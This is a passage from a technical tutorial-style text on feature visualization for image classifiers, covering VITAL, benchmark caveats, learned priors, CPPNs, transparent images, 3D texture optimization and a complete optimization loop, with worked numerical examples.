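Yin and colleagues also tested whether a new network could learn from the images. On CIFAR-10, they trained a student network to copy a ResNet-34's outputs on synthetic images, then tested it on real ones. The student's accuracy was 30.0% with DeepDream images and 91.4% with DeepInversion images, compared with 95.4% for the ResNet-34. The synthetic images must therefore have contained a great deal of information that also applies to real photographs. But this result concerns the network as a whole and doesn't show that every detail in an image excites its class.

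The stored statistics combine all classes and include channels the target does not use. The finished images tended to have simple backgrounds, such as green for grass or blue for ocean. Yin and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have kept little information about backgrounds, or that starting every image from the same type of noise may have made the results similar.

### Matching distributions of activations with VITAL

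*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the whole distribution of activations, because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. In a channel with four positions, activations of 0, 0, 3 and 3 have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, and so do activations of about 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 and 4.10. DeepInversion's penalty therefore can't distinguish a pattern that covers half the image from one that appears strongly in one place.

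VITAL starts with a set of reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training images with that label. For a hidden neuron, they are the patches of training images with the highest average activation, at most one from each image. VITAL then optimizes an image so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. This replaces activation maximization, so the objective has no term that rewards a higher class logit.

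The loss depends on sorting. For example, suppose the image being optimized has activations of 3, 0, 5 and 1 in one channel, while one reference image has 0, 4, 0 and 2, and another has 6, 0, 2 and 0.

1. Sort each reference image's activations from smallest to largest. This gives 0, 0, 2, 4 and 0, 0, 2, 6.
2. Average the sorted lists position by position to get 0, 0, 2, 5.
3. Give the smallest average to the position with the smallest activation in the optimized image, the next smallest to the next, and so on. The targets become 2, 0, 5 and 0.
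4. Compute the mean squared difference between the activations and their targets. Here it is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

The gradient lowers the activation of 3 towards 2 and the activation of 1 towards 0, and leaves the others unchanged. If the pattern filled the whole image, with an activation of 5 everywhere, the loss would be 14.75. The loss therefore penalizes repetition unless the reference images also contain it.

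Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so matching them in a shallow layer gives the right colours and textures but no layout. Deeper layers supply shape because each activation depends on a large region of the image, but they also add more high-frequency noise. Görgün and colleagues use five blocks of ResNet50 together and add jitter, weak total-variation and L2 penalties, and a transparency mask like MACO's. Complex scenes and objects with specific arrangements of parts, such as ambulances, remain difficult.

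For hidden neurons, an activation can be common in the reference images without affecting the target. Many animal photographs contain grass, for example, so plain matching would add grass to the picture for a neuron that detects ears. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before sorting. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target and divides its activation among the units that contributed to it, one layer at a time. An ear channel with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0.8 has a product of 3.2. If a grass channel has an activation of 5 but a relevance of 0, its product is 0, so the loss does not reward adding grass.

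VITAL normally leaves out this weighting for classes. When Görgün and colleagues included it for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the stem disappeared and the picture showed mainly the cap and its spore colour. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can interpret a picture and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. If the weighting is right, the stem in the standard picture comes from the reference photographs and contributes little to the network's decision.

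### The benchmark and the use of class images

The main benchmark uses three images per ImageNet class from each method. The next table gives the results for ResNet50. Both the network being visualized and CLIP classify the images, and CLIP does this by comparing each image with descriptions of all the classes. FID here uses activations from ResNet50's penultimate layer instead of from Inception v3.

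| Method | Correct according to ResNet50 | FID (lower is better) | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real images | – | – | 69.1% |

CLIP recognizes far more of VITAL's images than of the other methods' images, including for the other four networks tested. For ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, CLIP recognized 68.2% of VITAL's images, 3.9% of MACO's and 64.8% of real photographs.

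The low scores of the older methods deserve some caution. In the benchmark by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers recognized 91% of MACO's images for a ResNet, but here the visualized ResNet itself recognized only 29.4%. The networks and image sizes differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up.

A larger problem is that a method could do very well on this benchmark while ignoring the network. If it returned random training photographs with the right label, ResNet50 would usually classify them correctly, their FID would be close to the best possible, and CLIP would recognize them about as often as other real images. Yet we would learn nothing about ResNet50 from them. VITAL does much more than this, but it does use photographs of the class, and its scores partly reflect their use.

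An experiment by Görgün and colleagues gives some idea of how much. They kept ResNet50 unchanged and added images from other classes to the reference set.

| Images from other classes | Correct according to ResNet50 | FID | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 72.7 | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 86.7 | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 113.3 | 47.3% |

With 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy falls by 19 percentage points and FID nearly doubles, although the network hasn't changed. Both scores therefore measure the quality of the reference images as well as what the network has learned. ResNet50's own accuracy stays near 100%, so it can't reveal the contamination.

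The two realism measures can disagree, and neither alone is enough to identify the most informative image. With five reference images per class, VITAL's FID was 40.3, better than with 50, but CLIP recognized only 57.6% of the generated images.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing how strongly 90 hidden neurons responded to the visualizations and to the 50 real images that most activated each neuron. An area under the curve (AUC) of 0.5 would mean that a visualization activates a neuron more strongly than one of those real images half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. It's surprising that the Fourier method and MACO did worse than real images, since both maximize activation. Their random crops and noise lower the activation they can reach, but their settings may also not have suited these neurons.

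### Separating the prior from the network

To see what a prior can add, imagine a "bear" output that responds only to the texture of brown fur. Divide an image into its fur texture t and everything else, s. Since the output depends only on t, the distribution used by Plug and Play becomes

p(t, s | y) ∝ p(t) · p(y | t) · p(s | t).

The network appears only in p(y | t). Once the texture is fixed, the rest of the picture follows p(s | t), which comes entirely from the prior. If 80% of photographs with this texture show a bear's head, then 80% of the samples will show one, even though removing the head wouldn't change the network's output. A method that searches for the most probable image might include the head every time.

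Other methods would add the head for different reasons. A generator trained on photographs may have few codes that produce fur without an animal. The patch prior of Wei and colleagues could copy pieces of heads from other photographs of bears. VITAL's standard class objective would match activations from heads, legs and forests in the reference images, whether or not these affect the output. Its relevance weighting should remove the head if the relevance scores are correct.

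VITAL's standard objective doesn't use the final layer's weights. If you swapped the weights of the "bear" and "teapot" outputs but kept the labels on the reference images, VITAL's optimization for "bear" would still produce a bear, while activation maximization would produce a teapot. VITAL's class pictures therefore show how the network's earlier layers represent photographs of a class, but don't directly show what raises the class's logit.

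One defence, given in Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, is that the generator can portray whatever the target network has learned, even if people can't recognize it. The strongest evidence comes from the original generator paper, in which Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator but trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered versions of them. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, given the wrong colours for another, and blurred for the third.

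The generated images reflected the training data. Images for ordinary classes often showed coherent, naturally coloured and sharp objects, while those for altered classes showed cut-up, wrongly coloured or washed-out ones. A prior that always imposed a normal appearance couldn't have produced this difference.

Another experiment examined classes whose visualizations lacked a typical view, such as dogs that appeared as patches of fur. The researchers took five such classes and moved the training images that showed a typical view, such as a whole school bus, into new classes. After training, the visualizations of the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers, but those of the classes with the remaining images did not. In the original data, only 2% of the school bus images and 4% of the Irish terrier images showed the typical view, compared with 49% for brambling, a bird that the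 method drew well. The generator could therefore draw whole objects but did not produce them for every target.

These experiments are good evidence that the prior does not determine everything, but they are less informative about whether it adds small details. Rearranged quarters and wrong colours affect the whole image and appear in every training example of the altered class, so they strongly affect what the network learns. A generator trained on photographs may add a patch of grass under a lawn mower simply because lawn mowers usually stand on grass. This possibility weakens Nguyen and colleagues' argument that grass in the synthesized image for "lawn mower" should make us more confident that the neuron responds to grass.

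They also found that a CaffeNet trained on 10% of ImageNet (20.2% validation accuracy) gave worse pictures than one trained on all of it (57.4%), so picture quality depends partly on the target network. The weaker network's pictures were still recognizable, which could be due to the little it had learned or to the generator's training.

Direct Ascent Synthesis also supports the defence. Fort and Whitaker obtained coherent scenes from CLIP without a trained generator or reference photographs, which shows that a recognition model can supply a good deal of layout by itself. A natural-looking layout therefore isn't enough to prove that a learned prior added it. But CLIP learned from captions and may represent scenes more fully than CaffeNet, so this result doesn't settle where the layout comes from in a generator's picture of a CaffeNet neuron.

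A prior can also leave features out of a picture. Plug and Play made poor images for captions about people or giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set. The generator method also produced poor faces for neurons known to respond to faces. A feature may therefore be missing because the generator cannot draw it. Repeating the run with a weaker prior, such as the Fourier parameterization with random transformations, can reveal some of these omissions, even if the picture is less attractive.

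## CPPNs, transparent images and 3D textures

A learned prior takes its constraints from photographs, but a parameterization can also constrain an image through its form alone. It can also let the optimization adjust something other than an image, such as the surface pattern of a 3D object. The mapping from the adjustable numbers to the pixels only has to be differentiable, so that backpropagation can continue from the pixels back to those numbers. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists four ways the choice of parameterization affects the result.

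| Effect | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easier optimization | how fast the image improves | scaled Fourier coefficients |
| Different basins of attraction | which maximum a given start leads to | a component shared by several images |
| Added constraints | which images are possible | a small network that computes colours from positions |
| Optimizing another object | what the run produces | a transparent image or the texture of a 3D object |

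A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the optimization reaches the same maximum. One parameterization, such as scaled Fourier coefficients, can have several of these effects.

### Computing colour from position

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour:

(x, y) → (r, g, b).

Applying it to every position in a grid, always with the same weights, produces an image. Researchers originally evolved CPPNs, letting the network grow and choosing activation functions from a list. In feature visualization the structure stays fixed and gradient ascent adjusts the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight θ is

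∂L/∂θ = Σₚ ∂L/∂xₚ · ∂xₚ/∂θ,

where p runs over all the pixels.

The CPPN in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* has eight layers of 24 filters each. The network applies both arctan(a) and its square to each filter's output a, so the next layer receives 48 values. It has 8,451 weights and biases in total, less than 6% of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image, so it cannot produce most images of that size.

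Fine noise develops slowly because the gradient for each weight is a sum over pixels. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates, so as long as the CPPN is smooth, changing a weight affects them almost equally. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and their values change at rates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 as one weight increases. Multiplying each gradient by its rate and adding the results gives −0.02. If all four gradients were 1, the sum would be 2.06, about 100 times as large. A checkerboard pattern in the pixel gradients therefore mostly cancels in the sum, which may be why Lucid's CPPN code works with random transformations switched off.

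Fine patterns are also hard for a CPPN to represent. In a CPPN with only one filter per layer, the first layer can produce at most one rise and one fall along a row of pixels, because the coordinate rises steadily and a combination of arctan and its square can turn around only once. Each further layer can at most double the number of rising and falling stretches, so three layers give at most eight and eight layers give at most 2⁸ = 256. A row of 224 alternating pixels needs 223, so the eight-layer network could barely draw it, and only with precisely placed turning points. Layers with 24 filters can do much better, but the one-filter case suggests why *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* finds that deeper CPPNs produce finer detail than shallow ones.

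The activation function also affects how the image looks. If every layer uses a rectifier, the colour before the final sigmoid changes at a constant rate within each of many polygonal regions, so the image tends to have facets with straight edges. Arctan gives soft curves instead. Snelgrove and Tesfaldet (2018), in *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL*, describe these choices as determining which images are easy or hard to represent.

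A CPPN has no fixed resolution. Once its weights are known, applying it to a denser grid gives a larger picture without visible pixels. But the larger picture only adds smooth transitions between the old positions. Each pattern also covers more pixels, so the activation measured at the original size no longer applies.

### CPPN images as art and as evidence

CPPNs have attracted artists as much as researchers. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* compares the pictures to light paintings, in which artists shape coloured beams with prisms and mirrors. Changing one weight affects the whole picture, so broad patterns appear first and details later. Interpolating between the weights of two finished pictures produces an animation in which the whole picture changes smoothly. Snelgrove and Tesfaldet point out that CPPNs run easily in existing art software because they have the same structure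 as fragment shaders, the programs that calculate each pixel's colour in computer graphics. Lucent also includes a CPPN module.

The distinctive style of CPPN pictures makes them harder to interpret. Smooth curves and glowing colours may come from the CPPN rather than the target, and a target that detects fur may get a picture without fur. Repeating the run with another activation function helps, because a shape that appears in both pictures is less likely to be a product of either CPPN. A smooth picture isn't necessarily meaningful, since Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used CPPNs to evolve some of their fooling images.

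### Restoring texture with Fourier-CPPNs

Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019), in *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, tried to restore the missing texture. Their network gives each pixel a small set of Fourier coefficients instead of a colour, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into the colour at that point. They used 10 × 10 frequencies, so each colour channel is the real part of

I(x, y) = (1/10) Σᵤ Σᵥ F(u, v; x, y) · exp(2πi(ux + vy)/10),

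where u and v run from 0 to 9 and x and y count pixels. With a single frequency, u = v = 0, this is an ordinary CPPN.

A smooth network can now produce a rough texture. If the coefficient for u = 5 and v = 0 is 1 everywhere and the others are 0, the exponential alternates between 1 and −1 from each pixel to the next, so the image contains the finest possible stripes even though the network's output is constant. Where one texture changes into another, the output only has to change gradually from one set of coefficients to the other.

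Tesfaldet and colleagues tested this by reconstructing photographs of textures from their activations in VGG-19. The Fourier-CPPN had a lower error on every image, averaging 1.07 × 10⁵ against 1.6 × 10⁵ for the ordinary CPPN. The ordinary CPPN smeared tiger fur and failed to draw part of a honeycomb. This is good evidence that the Fourier-CPPN produces finer detail, but part of the gain may come from its larger size. Its last layer outputs 100 complex coefficients for each colour channel instead of one value. If each coefficient takes two numbers and the earlier layers stay the same, this adds more than 29,000 weights to the ordinary CPPN's 8,500 or so.

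A drawback of the Fourier-CPPN is that it tends to produce a tile that repeats every 10 pixels where an ordinary CPPN leaves a patch of flat colour. Enlarging the picture adds no finer detail, because the design fixes the highest available frequency. Optimizing one 224 × 224 image took about an hour.

Both of the paper's tasks, reconstruction and texture synthesis, match the activations of a given picture. Activation maximization is a harder test because a Fourier-CPPN with constant coefficients can produce the checkerboard pattern that an ordinary CPPN resists. A checkerboard gradient with a period of 2 pixels no longer cancels out when it reaches the coefficient for u = 5. Feature visualization with a Fourier-CPPN will therefore probably need random transformations again.

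### Aligning several images

To study how two neurons interact, one can make a series of images whose objective shifts from one neuron to the other,

(1 − t) · L₁ + t · L₂,

with t rising from 0 to 1. But each run settles on its own layout. If an eye is at the top left in one image and at the bottom right in the next, the change of position hides the smaller changes due to the objective. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* solves this by giving the images a common component:

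xᵢ = σ(Uᵢ + S).

Here Uᵢ belongs to image i alone, S is the same for all images and usually has a lower resolution, and σ is the sigmoid function.

Backpropagation sums the gradients from all the images to update S. Ignoring the sigmoid and the difference in resolution, if the gradients of six images contain the same change, plain gradient ascent makes that change seven times as fast as in separate runs, because each image receives it once through its own Uᵢ and six times through S. Changes that cancel out across the images happen at the same speed as in separate runs.

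*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates the effect with two numbers, x and y, that each minimize

L(z) = (z² − 1)².

This function has minima at 1 and −1, separated by a peak at 0. In separate runs, positive numbers go to 1 and negative ones to −1, so two random starts end with the same sign half of the time. Now write x = u + s and y = v + s. A step of gradient descent changes u by −ηL′(x), v by −ηL′(y) and s by −η(L′(x) + L′(y)), so that

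Δx = −η(2L′(x) + L′(y)),

Δy = −η(L′(x) + 2L′(y)),

where L′(z) = 4z(z² − 1).

If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, then L′(x) = −1.092 and L′(y) = 0.396. Optimized separately, y would fall by 0.396η in the first step and end at −1. With the shared part, it rises by 0.3η instead, because x's gradient also changes the shared part and outweighs y's own gradient. It soon crosses zero, and both x and y end at 1.

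Near zero, L′(z) is about −4z, so each step increases the sum x + y by 12η times its value and the difference x − y by only 4η times its value. The sum usually becomes larger in magnitude than the difference, which means x and y have the same sign. The size of the sum's advantage depends on the starting values, as this calculation for small steps shows.

| Random starting values | Same sign, separate runs | Same sign, with a shared part |
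|---|---|---|
| between −1 and 1 | 50% | about 60% |
| between −0.1 and 0.1 | 50% | about 96% |

The four solutions are the same, but the aligned ones now have larger basins of attraction. Sharing works best when the starting values are close to zero. If the same holds for images, starting from an almost uniform grey should help to align them, because no image has its own layout yet.

The shared part, S, complicates comparisons between neurons. If S made up the whole parameterization, every image would be identical whatever the neurons detected. A strong resemblance between neighbouring images is therefore weak evidence that the two neurons respond to similar things, but a difference that persists despite the sharing is more informative. The objective for the published animation also penalized differences between neighbouring images, so some of the animation's smoothness comes from that penalty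 rather than the parameterization.

### Transparent images

An image optimized for a single neuron doesn't show which parts matter to the neuron's activation. One area may be essential and another may have little effect, yet both contain vivid patterns. The problem is less serious in an image made for a whole channel, because optimizing the neurons at other positions fills the image with copies of the important pattern.

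*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds an opacity value α between 0 and 1, called the alpha channel, to every pixel. The network can't accept transparent images, so the program first blends the picture I with a background B:

O = I · α + B · (1 − α).

The network receives O, and the gradient flows back to both the colours and the opacities. MACO's transparency mask also fades unimportant areas, but it doesn't change the image the network receives.

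With a fixed background, opacity does not indicate which parts of the image matter to the target. On a black background, an opaque grey pixel and a half-transparent white one both give O = 0.5. If the target detects eyes, a black pupil may be essential, but the optimization could make it fully transparent without changing the network's input.

The solution is to draw a new random background for every step. A transparent pupil then changes colour each time, so the target responds reliably only if the pupil becomes opaque. Areas that stay transparent could contain almost anything. The researchers tried photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds and found no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough, so they settled on smooth noise.

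They also tried an adversarial background, which the program optimizes to lower the activation. They thought it might show more precisely which areas have to be opaque. It did no better than a random background, and areas near the object also seemed to become opaque, which would shield the target from the background.

Random backgrounds alone still give a fully opaque picture, since opacity keeps the ideal input intact. The objective therefore has to reward transparency:

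L_new = L · (1 − ᾱ),

where ᾱ is the average opacity. For an image of N pixels, the derivative with respect to one opacity is

∂L_new/∂αₚ = (1 − ᾱ) · ∂L/∂αₚ − L/N.

A pixel therefore becomes more opaque only if

∂L/∂αₚ > L / (N(1 − ᾱ)).

The threshold rises steeply with average opacity, from 2L/N at 0.5 to 10L/N at 0.9, so the two aims balance without a separate penalty weight.

As an example of what the mask selects, suppose an image has 100 pixels. Ten of them each add 1 to the activation when opaque, and the other 90 each add 0.01.

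| Opaque pixels | L | ᾱ | L(1 − ᾱ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ten important ones | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| The ten and half of the rest | 10.45 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| All | 10.9 | 1 | 0 |

The best image keeps only the ten pixels that matter. But the amount of transparency depends on the objective as well as the target. If all 100 pixels contributed 0.1 each, L would be 10ᾱ and the product would be highest at ᾱ = 0.5, so half of the image would end up transparent even though every part mattered equally. The mask is therefore evidence of relative importance, and a transparent area isn't necessarily irrelevant.

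The formula also works only if the activation, L, is positive. Logits and activations before a rectifier can be negative, and then a higher average opacity brings the product closer to zero, which counts as an improvement. One remedy is to start with an ordinary run until the activation is positive. Another is to add a separate penalty that keeps the average opacity near a chosen value, such as the 0.25 used in Lucid's code for comparing backgrounds.

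An opaque area can also matter to a unit only in combination with its surroundings. For example, a unit that detects a dark outline against a light area may need a strip of light pixels next to the outline. The strip would appear in the picture even though the unit would not respond to it alone.

### Meshes and UV maps

The same idea applies to textures for 3D objects, with a 3D scene in place of the layered picture. Graphics programs usually store an object's shape as a mesh, a collection of connected triangles. The object's colours come from a flat image called the texture. A UV map gives each corner of a triangle a position (u, v) in this image, and the program colours the triangle with the part of the image between those three positions.

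A closed surface can't lie flat without cuts, much as orange peel has to tear, so the texture consists of separate patches. If one makes an ordinary feature visualization and uses it as the texture, three faults appear on the object:

- Seams are visible where two patches meet, because the flat optimization treats their edges as unrelated parts of the image.
- Patterns point in different directions, because the patches may be rotated relative to one another in the texture.
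- Patterns differ in size, because the UV map doesn't allot texture in proportion to surface area. If two patches both get 100 × 100 texture pixels but one covers an area twice as wide, its patterns look twice as wide on the object.

### Optimizing through the renderer

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* avoids these faults by optimizing the object's appearance as a camera would show it. The shape stays fixed. Each optimization step works as follows.

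1. Choose a random camera position, pointing at the centre of the object.
2. Render the object. For every pixel on the screen, find its position in the texture and take a weighted average of the nearest texture pixels.
3. Run the rendered view through the network and backpropagate the objective to the view's pixels.
4. Transfer each pixel's gradient to the texture pixels that supplied its colour, using the same weights.
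5. Update the texture, which begins as random Fourier coefficients.

For a fixed camera c, the rendering is a linear function of the texture t. It has the form x = M_c t + b_c, where b_c is the background, and the transfer in step 4 is

∇ₜL = M_cᵀ ∇ₓL.

If a screen pixel takes its colour from four texture pixels with weights of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, a gradient of 2 at the screen pixel adds 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 to their gradients.

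Two texture pixels on opposite sides of a cut may be far apart in the texture but adjacent on the screen. A pattern that crosses the cut raises the activation only if the two sides match, so optimization removes the seam. Orientation and size also become consistent because the network receives the rendered object, not the flat texture. The texture can have far more pixels than any single view, because each view updates only the parts it shows. But the cameras may miss some areas, such as the underside of the object, and these keep their random starting pattern.

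### The debt to adversarial objects

The method resembles one that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed for a different purpose. They wanted objects that a classifier would misidentify from almost any angle, so they maximized

E_τ[log P(y | τ(t)) − λ · d(τ(t), τ(t₀))],

where τ renders the texture t from a random viewpoint, y is the wrong class, t₀ is the original texture, and d measures how different the two renderings look to a person. The first term is the averaged objective of transformation robustness, with viewpoints, lighting and background colours as the transformations. They called the approach Expectation Over Transformation. The linear form of the rendering also comes from their paper.

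"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" optimized the textures of ten 3D models, using 20 randomly chosen wrong classes as targets for each. Inception v3 assigned the intended wrong class to 83.4% of the test views on average. Computing a new view was slow, so each step used a batch of 40 views and could reuse up to 32 from the step before. The paper also tested a 3D-printed turtle with a texture optimized for "rifle". In 100 photographs taken from different angles, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

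The printed object still looked like a turtle to people. A pattern can therefore affect the network from many viewpoints without showing people what the network detects. The term d explains much of this, because it favors changes that people barely notice. Feature visualization has no such term, so the texture can change freely. A wide range of transformations still gives some protection, because Athalye and colleagues found that it generally requires a larger change to the texture. By their measure, the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for 3D textures as for flat images, although the objects and transformations differed.

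Another weakness of a 3D texture as evidence about a network is that the object's shape can raise the activation by itself. On a model of a rabbit, a unit that detects ears may respond to the outline regardless of the texture. Rendering the object in plain grey and recording the activation from each angle would show how much the shape contributes. The texture is also optimized across many viewpoints, so it may be a compromise between patterns that suit different views. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* demonstrates the method with striking examples but doesn't show that they reveal anything about a unit that couldn't be learned from a flat image.

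### Painting in a borrowed style

The clearest use of 3D textures so far is artistic. To redraw an object's surface in the style of a painting, the program renders each random view twice, once with the original texture and once with the new one. The original view provides the content, and the painting provides the style through its Gram matrix, the table of summed products of channel activations. In one example, a rabbit's eyes stayed in place but became star-like swirls in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

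Optimizing each view separately would put every element of the style into every view, so stars would appear wherever the camera pointed. The program therefore compares the painting with a moving average over recent views:

Ḡ ← 0.95 · Ḡ + 0.05 · G,

where G is the current view's Gram matrix and 0.95 is the setting in Lucid's code. If the painting has a value of 10 for one pair of channels, the average is also 10 and the current view has 0, the new average is 9.5. The loss registers a shortfall of 0.5 instead of 10, so a view without stars costs little as long as other views contain them. For the gradient, the program treats the average as though it were the current view's matrix, so the current view can still be corrected.

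Rendering several views at each step would have a similar effect but take more memory. With the moving average, a single consumer graphics card can handle textures of more than 10 million pixels.

### Changing the shape as well

Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, had already made a 3D version of DeepDream that changes the shape as well as the texture. Optimizing the shape is difficult because ordinary rendering gives no useful gradient for the positions of a triangle's corners. A screen pixel takes the triangle's colour if its centre lies inside the triangle, and some other colour otherwise. Moving a corner very slightly almost never changes whether the centre is inside, so the derivative of the pixel's colour is zero almost everywhere.

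Their renderer replaces the sudden change with a gradual one when it computes the gradient. If a corner has to move a distance δ before the triangle's edge reaches the pixel's centre, and the pixel's brightness would then change by ΔI, the derivative is

ΔI/δ.

For a black pixel that lies 4 pixels beyond the edge of a white triangle, this is 1/4. The renderer uses it only when a brighter pixel would improve the objective, since moving the edge outwards can't make a black pixel darker. The rendered image is the same as an ordinary renderer's.

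For DeepDream, they maximized the squared activations of one layer of GoogLeNet over 1,000 steps, with four random views per step. They drew each view at twice the width and height, then shrank it, which reduces jagged edges. The learning rate for the corners was 200 times smaller than for the textures. Each triangle had only a very small texture, whereas *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* kept the shape fixed and obtained much more detailed surfaces. Optimizing the shape as well as the texture also makes the picture harder to interpret, because a change in activation can come from either or both.

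According to the survey *Advances in 3D Neural Stylization* (2023), differentiable renderers now serve mainly to make a mesh match a given image, text or 3D shape. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) still optimizes a scene directly for a recognition model's response. It starts from a neural radiance field, a network that maps positions in space to colour and density, much like a CPPN with a third coordinate. It adjusts the network until CLIP scores views of the scene as matching a caption.

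Optimizing for CLIP's response alone produced scenes that filled the whole view and contained half-transparent patches floating in space, high-frequency detail and unrealistic shapes. These scored well with CLIP but looked wrong to people, and the paper compares them to DeepDream's artifacts. Requiring a single scene to work from a limited set of viewpoints was therefore not enough to exclude meaningless patterns. One remedy was to place random backgrounds of blurred noise, textures and checkerboards behind the object during optimization. As with transparent images, this made the scene less likely to depend on any particular background and favoured a separate object in the foreground.

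Poole and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the idea of a differentiable image parameterization but replaced CLIP with a diffusion model. Their method adds noise ε to a rendered view x, has the diffusion model estimate the noise from the noisy view and a caption, and follows

E[w · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ]

downhill, where ε̂ is the estimate, w a weight that depends on the noise level, and θ the parameters of the 3D scene. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) applies the same gradient to a scene made of 3D Gaussians, and *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) notes that both the diffusion model and the 3D representation are interchangeable. The mathematics is close to that of feature visualization with a learned prior, but there is no target unit. The finished object shows what the diffusion model associates with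 a caption, without isolating what any part of the model detects.

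## Assembling a run and correcting its faults

A complete run combines a parameterization, random transformations, an objective and sometimes a penalty in one loop. The version below uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,560 steps, the optimizer settings from *Feature Visualization*.

### The complete loop

```
freeze the network's weights
z = small random Fourier coefficients

for step = 1 to 2560:
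    x = image(z)                # 1/f scaling, inverse FFT, colours, sigmoid
    y = transform(x)            # new random shifts, scale and rotation
    a = target activation for normalize(y)
    loss = -a + λ * penalty(x)  # λ = 0 in the 2017 recipe
    g = gradient of loss with respect to z
    z = Adam update of z using g, learning rate 0.05

    if step is 10, 20, 40, 80, ..., 2560:
        save x, its activation, its penalty and its spectrum
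```

Adam minimizes the loss, so the loss should be the negative of the target's activation. Without the minus sign, the run produces an image that suppresses the target. The "normalize" step converts the colours to the scale used in training. The network should be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout layers switch off units at random and batch-normalization layers use the statistics of the current image, so the objective keeps changing.

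The network receives the transformed copy y, but the penalty applies to the image x. Rotation and scaling blur the copy slightly, so a penalty on y would miss some of the noise. For the earlier row of alternating pixels, a total-variation penalty based on absolute differences would be half as large on y as on x.

The activation for y fluctuates because each step uses a new transformation, so the program should also record the activation for x. Interpreting that value requires comparing it with the target's activations on ordinary photographs.

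Saving an image each time the step count doubles gives nine images for the whole run. If the last two look alike, a longer run probably won't help much. If high-frequency content increases between steps 640 and 1,280 but the picture gets no clearer, the earlier image is probably better.

Testing the program on an early layer first also helps. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran a basic version of their method, without the full set of regularizers, on early layers of Stable Diffusion and got clear geometric and colour patterns. They attribute this to the gradient passing through fewer convolutional blocks. If even an early layer gives static, the code is the first thing to check.

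### Noise that fades during the run

Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, used a similar loop on an unusual image classifier. Their network has no fixed order of layers. Instead, small classifiers called routers send each patch of the image from one module to another. The researchers recorded the routers' choices for a photograph, then started from noise and optimized an image to make the same choices more probable. When each patch visits one module at a time, the objective is

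O = Σₛ Σₜ ρ(s, t),

where ρ(s, t) is the probability, at routing step s, of the module that patch t of the photograph visited.

| Setting | 2017 recipe | 2025 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | scaled Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colours | the same |
| Adam's learning rate | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Steps | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Geometric changes | the sequence described earlier | 6-pixel jitter, rotation up to 10°, scaling up to 10% |
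| Colour changes | none | a random factor and constant for each channel |
| Pixel noise | none | variance falls linearly from 1 to 0 |
| Explicit penalty | none | squared differences between neighbours, weight 0.01 |

The learning rates aren't directly comparable, because their effect on the pixels depends on how each program scales the coefficients.

The added noise starts with a standard deviation equal to the difference between black and white. Cowsik and colleagues explain that large-scale features withstand noise better, so they settle first, and finer features settle as the noise fades.

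A rough calculation shows how this could work. Averaging independent noise over n × n pixels divides its standard deviation by n. If a shape differs from its surroundings by 0.3, we can assume it stands out once the standard deviation of the averaged noise falls below 0.3.

| Width of the shape | Stands out from about step |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels or more | 1 |
| 3 pixels | 389 |
| 2 pixels | 1,311 |
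| 1 pixel | 1,864 |

A network doesn't simply average blocks of pixels, so real thresholds will differ, but the schedule has much the same purpose as Øygard's shrinking blur. The noise stays strong for most of the run because its variance falls linearly. The standard deviation is still 0.71 halfway through and drops below 0.1 only in about the last 20 steps.

Cowsik and colleagues report no comparison without the noise, so its contribution is unknown. MACO uses much weaker, constant noise, and removing it in an ablation made FID moderately worse.

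Their colour changes are also stronger than in the original ColorShift. About a third of the random factors fall outside the range that Ghiasi and colleagues allowed, and the random constant has a standard deviation of 1. These changes push the optimization to ignore colour even if the routers use it, which complicates one of the paper's conclusions. The optimized image for a photograph of yellow peppers contained pink ones, and a black dog became white. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that routing depends on meaning. Repeating the run without the random colour changes would be a fairer test.

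### A tuning study in Stable Diffusion

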